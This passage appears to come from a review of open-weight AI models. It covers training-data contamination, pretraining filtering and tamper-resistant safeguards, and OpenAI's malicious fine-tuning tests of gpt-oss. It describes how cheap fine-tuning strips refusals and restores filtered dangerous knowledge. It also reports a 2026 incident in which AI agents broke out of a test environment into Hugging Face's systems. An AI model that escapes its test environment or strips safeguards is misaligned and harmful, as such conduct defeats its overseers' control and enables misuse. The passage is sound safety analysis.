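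*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) used the weights to look for memorized answers, and identified layers that seem to switch a model from reasoning to recall. But it treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study needed to show, because the model could have learned to solve the question instead. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still described three competing explanations and left the matter open.

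### What the training data would settle

With the training data, a researcher could search for all 500 questions, count the copies of each and see which came with solutions. They could then check whether random rewards helped more on the questions that were in the data. With only the weights, they have to infer all this from the model's output. The completion test can detect a question that the model memorised word for word, but it can miss one that was paraphrased in the training data. It also does not show whether the text came from a general collection of web pages or from material that Alibaba selected for mathematics.

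In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out how much access different kinds of research need. A closed model is enough to show that some behaviour is possible, or to produce a solution that others can check. For measuring or comparing models, they recommend open weights, partly because a closed service's answers may depend on hidden instructions, filters or web searches as well as the model. Updates can also change the results. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%.

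Michaelov and colleagues say that weights are only sometimes enough to explain why a model behaves as it does, and that a researcher may also need the training data or code. In the Qwen experiments, for example, anyone could measure the effect of random rewards and repeat the measurement on the same model, but the cause lay partly in text that only Alibaba had. Michaelov and colleagues also call open weights sufficient for evaluation in their summary, which is arguably too generous. They acknowledge elsewhere that an unknown overlap between training and test questions can badly distort a result, as it does for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500.

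The Allen Institute makes the best-known models without this problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with the weights, the full training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of copies of the model saved during training. Olmo 3, released late in 2025, is similarly complete and lets researchers trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it learned from. They can also use saved copies from each stage to find when an ability first appeared.

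Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 for research on reinforcement learning. They complain that all the leading open work in this area had used models with undisclosed training data, so contamination could make false rewards look as good as true ones. After they removed practice problems that overlapped with their model's earlier training text, training with random rewards did not improve its performance.

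That result is consistent with the contamination explanation but does not prove it, because random rewards had not helped OLMo 2 either. A better test would be to train two copies of an Olmo model, one with the MATH-500 questions and solutions added to its data, and then give both random rewards. If only that copy improved, that would show contamination is enough to cause the effect. Researchers can run this experiment on Olmo because they know what else is in the data.

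Fully open models are no longer much weaker than open-weight models of the same size. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 78.1% on AIME 2025. The open-weight Qwen3 model of that size scored 80.8% and 70.9%, after training on about six times as much text. Qwen3 was clearly ahead on graduate-level science questions. The larger gap is in scale. The biggest fully open models in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison had 70 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models of 2026 have more than 2 trillion. Outsiders can study the weights of models that large, but not their training data.

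### How researchers use open weights

The reasoning experiments are a few prominent cases. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked more widely in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They read 516 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families in the title or abstract, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and the first two generations of Qwen. In 242 of the papers, the researchers used a model in a way that required its weights.

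| Use | What it involves | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studying its weights or activations | 27% |
| Compression | Making it smaller or less precise | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, such as handling longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining text and image models | 8% |
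| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different chips | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. All of these uses need the weights except fine-tuning and examination, which some APIs allow in a limited form.

CSET also looked at about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 135 that had used one. In the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, researchers did almost nothing but prompt the model and study its answers. CSET had to search separately for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, and it found eight, all using versions of GPT-3. Researchers also could not rely on a restricted service to stay the same. During the CSET study, OpenAI halved the amount of data customers could upload for fine-tuning, from 1 GB to 512 MB.

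By this measure, s1 and *Spurious Rewards* are typical. Both fine-tuned a model under CSET's categories, which count reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. Of the fine-tuning papers, 86% gave a model new data, as s1 did. Some of the other work had wide effects. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way of computing attention, and at least seven other papers in the sample later used the method.

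The figures do not measure what share of all AI research depends on open weights. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, and considered at most the 100 most-cited papers for each model family. Their sample also stops before Qwen2.5 and R1 and therefore misses the surge of work on reasoning. None of the eight families came with its training data, so the study could not measure what full openness adds.

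University researchers contributed to 87% of the 242 papers and company researchers to 50%, including 35% on which the two groups worked together. About 65% of the papers had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one in China. Universities gain a lot from models they could not afford to train, but they also publish more than companies do, which Miller and colleagues think is probably the main reason for their large share.

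### The cost of computing

Most of the models in CSET's sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one graphics processor or a small cluster. The reasoning experiments used models in the same range. Wu and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Muennighoff and colleagues used one with 32 billion.

Even at these sizes, reinforcement learning can cost far more than s1's $14. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the computing used to develop Olmo 3 and found that generating practice answers took more time and energy than updating the weights. Checking a result on several model families, as Shao and colleagues recommend, multiplies the cost.

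Building a fully open model is beyond almost any university. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips:

1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.38 million chip-hours ≈ $2.75 million

The Allen Institute also used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a US government supercomputer, with a different kind of chip, to generate training data for the Olmo 3 models. The $2.75 million does not include this computing or the experiments before the final run. Few organisations can spend so much on a model and then give everything away, which helps to explain why so few models are fully open.

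The largest open-weight models are free to download but too big for most academic groups to study closely. Fully fine-tuning GLM-5.3, for example, would take around $1.5 million worth of chips at early-2025 prices. Renting the chips for a short experiment costs much less, but a group has to pay again for each reward function it compares.

Shared facilities remove part of the obstacle. Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which run widely used open models and give researchers free access to the models' internal states. Commercial hosts also offer cheap access to open models, and some return the probabilities behind each answer. These services are more useful for examining a model than for retraining it.

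Researchers therefore still run most training experiments on small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Shao and colleagues found that their smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, perhaps because they had retained less from their original training. If that trend continues, a model with a trillion parameters could be even easier to misjudge than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and far fewer outside researchers could afford the experiments needed to check.

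## Deep Ignorance: can safeguards survive the release of weights?

Developers usually build safeguards into a model near the end of training, after it has read a vast amount of text, some of it about dangerous subjects. Refusal training shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model uses its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that fine-tuning can often undo such training cheaply.

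In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford took a different approach. They removed text about dangerous biology before training, so that the model would never learn it. Their models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. That is still a small obstacle in absolute terms, and later results have been mixed.

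### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Earlier research mostly tried to remove knowledge after a model had acquired it, which is known as unlearning. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces activations close to a random pattern, while the activations for ordinary text stay much the same. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. Some researchers disturb the activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then train the model not to show it.

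Models treated in these ways score badly on questions about the forbidden subject, but they tend to regain the knowledge quickly. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. Defences that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

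O'Brien and colleagues think that training of this kind rarely removes a model's underlying knowledge, so an attacker can recover it with much less data than teaching it would take. If the model had never been trained on the material, the attacker would have to teach it from scratch.

### How the filter worked

The filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from thousands of scientific papers on risky biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 examples estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain dangerous material.

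Most documents needed only a word search, so the process was cheap. The team compared the computation for the full two-stage filter with that for training one model:

2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the main training text. The "weak filter" model was trained on the same main text, but for the last part of training the team used the classifier to restore some flagged documents. The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model for comparison.

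Deep Ignorance measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

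| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they rated each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, perhaps because test-taking tricks still helped. The strong filter barely changed general ability. The weak filter's gain came almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

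### How much hostile training it withstood

The team then fine-tuned the models on text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, a larger test than any the team found in earlier work on language models with at least a billion parameters. They also still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking.

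Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had read in training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would take about 10 hours on a single H200 chip:

10 hours × $5 per hour = $50

Computing power is clearly not much of a barrier to attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding suitable text could be a bigger one. The biology test's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and related material, and hazardous text might be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of a barrier this is, and it would have to stop every capable attacker, because any one of them could share the resulting model.

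The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false information about dangerous biology. A language model rewrote scientific papers to include errors, some subtle and some obvious, and the team mixed the altered papers into the last part of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and sometimes the models' scores on the biology tests went up. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

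### Where filtering falls short

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

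A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But experts search better than beginners, and models that know the subject may likewise search better than models that don't. Casper and colleagues know of no test that compares large models with and without that knowledge when both can search the web.

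The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In another version, the team discarded a document only if the classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the main training text instead of 8.4%. By that standard, almost nine-tenths of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. The general tests showed little damage, but they may miss losses that would matter to a biologist.

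The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs particular documents to learn a scientific fact, but can write abuse or agree to a harmful request without special knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

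Hacking is a harder case for filtering because attackers and defenders study the same flaws. A model that had read nothing about how attackers break into software would be little help in securing it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question.

They also report that a form of filtering OpenAI's researchers tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. The reason is unclear. The filter may have been too narrow or missed too much, and developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it. Anthropic had reported positive results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. In a forum post, O'Brien said these findings were difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's and called for more public research.

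### Tests across model sizes in 2026

A reply to that post objected that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart. A more capable model might work out the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology. Several teams have since trained models of different sizes to test whether filtering works less well on larger ones. All the models in the four studies below had fewer than the 6.9 billion parameters used in *Deep Ignorance*, and the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many.

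Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases, which lets a model learn from the rest of the page. At the largest size, a model trained with the medical words hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

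Resistance to fine-tuning was less impressive. In the largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method, while undoing the hiding of words took 13 times as many. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore depend on the subject, the filter and the unlearning method.

The study eased one worry about filtering, that an ignorant model might not recognise what it should refuse. After refusal training, the models trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused few other questions. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

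In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to train against medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
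|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

Suppression became much more effective as models grew, but filtering alone did not. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training text, and 100,000 is roughly the length of a novel. Both are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the measures differ. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers much faster than the facts needed to answer questions. On medical questions, the models with suppression kept some advantage over those with filtering alone throughout the longest fine-tuning test, but by the end they were no better protected than models trained with hidden medical words.

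Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers often release such models openly, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Excluding these proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

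Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost ability. The cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring the ability in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $16,000 to $26,000, though that extrapolates far beyond the data. The researchers did not count the cost of finding the data, because most of what these models need is already public. A shortage of text might protect a filtered language model, but these models have little such protection. The tests measured predictions about proteins, so they don't show how much filtering, or undoing it, changes the risk of a biological attack.

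In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained the largest models in this group, with up to 5 billion parameters. They too found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size for the removed subjects and stayed small for everything else. They mainly proposed storing sensitive knowledge in separate parts of a model, so they added small modules to each layer and used each module for one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Switching a module off left a model much like one that had never been trained on the subject.

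A developer could publish the model without its virology module and keep the full version for approved laboratories. The same arrangement might ease the problem with hacking, since it could give defenders the knowledge without giving it to everyone. But the researchers tested how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into a computer. They also used only about half a million tokens to try to restore the missing knowledge, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of it.

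### The remaining technical problems

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems in five areas. They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 to see which safeguards the developers mentioned.

| Area | A central problem | Model families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Filtering accurately across languages, images and very large collections | 6 of 10 |
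| Tamper-resistant training | Removing knowledge without damaging useful skills | None |
| Tests of tampering | Finding the worst result an attacker could achieve | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | Giving partial access without exposing the whole model | None |
| Tracing models | Identifying a model after others have changed it | None |

A developer may use a safeguard without reporting it, so the last column shows only what outsiders can learn. The discussions of training data in the six reports that include one range from a sentence or two to a full section, and some describe later safety training instead of filtering the original text.

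Testing whether safeguards resist tampering is difficult because a defence can survive one kind of change and fail against another. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can compress it, merge it with others or edit its weights directly, and researchers have rarely tested defences against all of these. Trying every variation is impractical, and there is no agreed list of the ones that matter most. A developer that tests only a few can easily overestimate how well its safeguards work.

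In a staged release, a developer could let people download most of a model's layers and keep the others on its own servers, then watch how people used the model before publishing the rest. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, particularly if there are few of them. Exchanging data with the developer's servers for every token also makes the model slow. Encrypting the whole model would be safer, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

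Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights to help researchers trace a harmful model to its source, but ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can erase the mark. Another proposal would let a developer prove mathematically that it had left certain material out of training. Outsiders could then check the filtering without seeing the training data, but the calculations still take far too much computing power for models trained on trillions of tokens.

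Casper and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to work on these problems, because better safeguards cost money and will always have limits. Of the ten model families, only gpt-oss came with published tests of what hostile fine-tuning could achieve.

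## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open models in what its president, Greg Brockman, called "a long time" (Fortune, 2025). It had postponed the release in July for more safety tests. Its researchers estimated what an attacker might do with the weights by training private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them. These copies stayed below OpenAI's own danger threshold and did little better than open models already available. Both findings contributed to the decision to release.

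### Training a dangerous copy

Developers had usually tested open models for misuse by counting how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Their alternative is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains a copy to be as capable as possible at something harmful and measures how capable it becomes.

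The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then to do better in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the risk that AI will speed up AI research, but the team thought gpt-oss was so far below the threshold for that risk that fine-tuning would not bring it there.

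The threshold, called High, comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Under the policy, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Anyone running the downloaded weights could ignore OpenAI's external safeguards, so releasing a model that reached High would have been hard to reconcile with the policy.

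The team compared the altered copies with o3, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both areas. A model that scores no better than o3 is probably below High too. The team also compared the copies with three open models (an updated DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) to see what gpt-oss would add to the models already available.

### What the altered models could do

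The biology tests covered practical knowledge, planning, and finding mistakes in laboratory work. The table combines the comparisons by Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
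| Knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

In the model card, o3 is ahead on the second test as well. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference means little anyway.

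SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, gave the models four more tests. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the web better. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Filtering its training text had not weakened it much in biology, since it did about as well there as a similar OpenAI model without the filter.

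In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. It had no refusals to remove, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of that model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored 3 points below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help.

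Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but probably not while trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area.

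### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the evaluation group METR. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added a test based on procedures that had never been online, described the assumed attacker more precisely, and reported separately how often a model failed because it refused.

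METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and describes its review as deliberately narrow. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's account of the review. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

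METR was most concerned about how OpenAI decides that a model is High. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, so the decision depended heavily on the fourth, which covered published lab procedures. The first version of that test had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. A reviewer suggested leaving the test out of the decision because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that nothing else would fill the gap.

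METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it weighs test results, possible threats and safeguards together. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore know roughly how gpt-oss compares with o3, but not how close either model came to High.

### The marginal-risk argument

Comparing gpt-oss with existing open models was a way of measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the concept for open models, and a US government report adopted it the same year. An open model that repeats facts from Wikipedia, for example, adds little to the danger from those facts. In outline, the case for releasing gpt-oss was:

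1. The risk of a release is what it adds to the means people already have.
2. gpt-oss would add little, even after malicious fine-tuning.
3. A release that adds little risk is acceptable.

OpenAI did not rely on this argument alone. Its finding that gpt-oss was below High was about absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. Wallace and colleagues also stress that their study was only one input to the company's decision.

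Kapoor and colleagues divide a full assessment of marginal risk into six steps: naming the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily new defences could counter it, and stating the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a good deal to the risk from fake sexual images of real people.

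By this standard, the gpt-oss study is strong on the threat, the comparison with other models and the uncertainties, but it has little on defences. How much a better biology score matters depends partly, for instance, on whether companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, but Wallace and colleagues treat test scores as the only factor in marginal risk.

### Whether only the added risk counts

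The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea that other people's recklessness can excuse one's own. It describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month, and asks whether the existence of a second careless laboratory would make that risk acceptable.

It would not, but marginal risk gives the same answer. If the laboratories are independent, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic in a given month is:

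1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

Adding a second laboratory almost doubles the risk, so the marginal risk of either one is large. But an attacker who already has one open model gains little from another with the same knowledge. The argument for gpt-oss therefore holds only to the extent that an attacker could use one model in place of the other.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so another popular model adds to them even if it is no more capable than the rest. An attacker can also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

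Hardware requirements also affect misuse risk. According to Fortune, gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1's weights would fill more than eight such chips at one byte per parameter. Even if gpt-oss only equalled R1 on biology tests, it would make that ability available to many more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.

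### A baseline that rises with every release

Suppose developers regard a 3-point gain on a dangerous-knowledge test as too small to matter, and each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last. After ten releases the best score is 30 points higher, though no developer thought its own release was a significant step. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect.

SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek-R1, then the best open model available for comparison. Other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 before OpenAI had finished testing, and OpenAI's further tests showed that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. These releases lowered the estimate of what gpt-oss would add.

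*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes an alternative, fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023. Each new model's score would then include the gains of all the models released since that date. The authors found that developers are inconsistent about which kind they use.

An absolute limit would also stop small increases in risk from adding up across releases. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk because a series of releases could otherwise reach High without any sudden jump. OpenAI's High threshold can serve as such a limit, but as long as its criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it stays the same.

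Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has also allowed it to relax the safeguards it requires at this threshold if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would do this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It did not need this exception for gpt-oss. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. They also doubt that a company can judge a competitor's model and safeguards well enough to apply the exception.

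### What OpenAI's own test could miss

A malicious fine-tuning test shows what one team could do in limited time. Another team, or the same one a year later, might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues say that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, and that teaching the model more biology might have helped. METR adds that OpenAI left some actors out of the study, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result.

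In OpenAI's defence, few attackers have training methods as good as its own. The team also tried several other ways to improve the altered model's hacking, and none raised its score by more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that the team missed a large improvement, at least with the methods of 2025. But OpenAI cannot reverse the release if someone later finds a better method.

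An incident in 2026 gave another reason for caution. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of newer models, AI agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, concedes that the company had underestimated its models' ability to hack real systems. The incident shows that OpenAI's tests can underestimate a model, but it involved much stronger models than gpt-oss, so it does not show that the 2025 results were wrong.

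OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and web access, but tested the three other open models without fine-tuning and mostly without the web. Wallace and colleagues concede that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. This error does not weaken the marginal-risk argument, because if the other models are more dangerous than they looked, gpt-oss adds even less risk than OpenAI calculated.

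The same error is less reassuring for the public, since it would mean that the models already in circulation are more dangerous than anyone has measured. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say they did not have the capacity to retrain every competitor's model, and each developer is better placed to test its own.

### Whether a small added risk is enough

Kapoor and colleagues say that their method cannot settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and even a small added risk needs some benefit to justify it. It also does not count what people lose if the developer withholds the weights, and it cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

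OpenAI could point to several benefits of releasing gpt-oss openly. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as well as o3, and a clinic with little money or strict privacy rules could run it on its own computer. OpenAI also avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, so that other researchers could study whether misbehaviour can be detected by reading a model's reasoning. More generally, Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let people outside a few companies decide how a model should behave, and increase competition among businesses building on AI.

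The benefits of gpt-oss should also be measured against the models that were already available. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already supplied most of what an attacker could get from gpt-oss, they had also supplied much of what a hospital or researcher could get from it. The main advantages gpt-oss added were its small size relative to its ability, its medical performance and an American alternative to Chinese models. These are real advantages, though its small size also helps attackers.

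*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects less to OpenAI's conclusion than to who reached it. It describes the comparison with existing models as a moving target and criticises OpenAI for deciding by its own rules without outside oversight. It also reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. OpenAI had planned for this by testing a version that no longer refused harmful requests, so the number of copies does not contradict its results. However, the refusals provided protection only for a short time.

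### Other developers, and OpenAI a year later

Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable tests. In *Beyond the Binary*, they found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for when to release a model openly.

By late 2026, more developers were assessing open models before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the American company assessed its open model Inkling, and commits the company to considering both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It favours staged releases and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the company's own thresholds, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners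 tested the model. Developers still choose their own tests and limits, so their results are hard to compare.

OpenAI became more worried about open models. At the launch of gpt-oss, Brockman had called them "complementary" to the company's other products. Early in 2026, OpenAI began offering its strongest hacking capabilities only to defenders it had vetted. In August, Brockman wrote that open models were only a few months behind in these skills, and that the next one "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identifies that next model as GLM-5.3, based on a link in his post.

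Brockman predicted a large marginal risk from the release of GLM-5.3, whereas OpenAI had found a small one for its own model, gpt-oss, a year earlier. The two judgements are compatible because GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking than gpt-oss. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the warning, since it competes with Z.ai and sells security tools. Brockman urged organisations to use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers found them, and did not call for a ban on open models.

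In an October 2026 interview with Vanity Fair, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported open models but expected them to cause a "tsunami" of cybersecurity incidents (赵, *Altman深度访谈*). He said society would have to accept some quite serious incidents in return for the freedom that comes with widely available AI. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) describes this as a rejection of Anthropic's call for slower development.

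In 2025, OpenAI had defended the release of gpt-oss largely by arguing that it would add little risk. Altman now accepted that open models would add a lot of risk, but argued that the benefits were worth it. Supporting that claim requires evidence about the size of both the risks and the benefits, which malicious fine-tuning cannot provide. Altman also said that the political process, rather than technology companies alone, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

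## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: open models with strong hacking skills

GLM-5.3, the model behind Brockman's warning, came from Z.ai, a Beijing company that Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably already the best open model at hacking when Z.ai published it on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.3 followed in August and more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of writing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks before releasing them.

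### How GLM-5.2 compared with closed models

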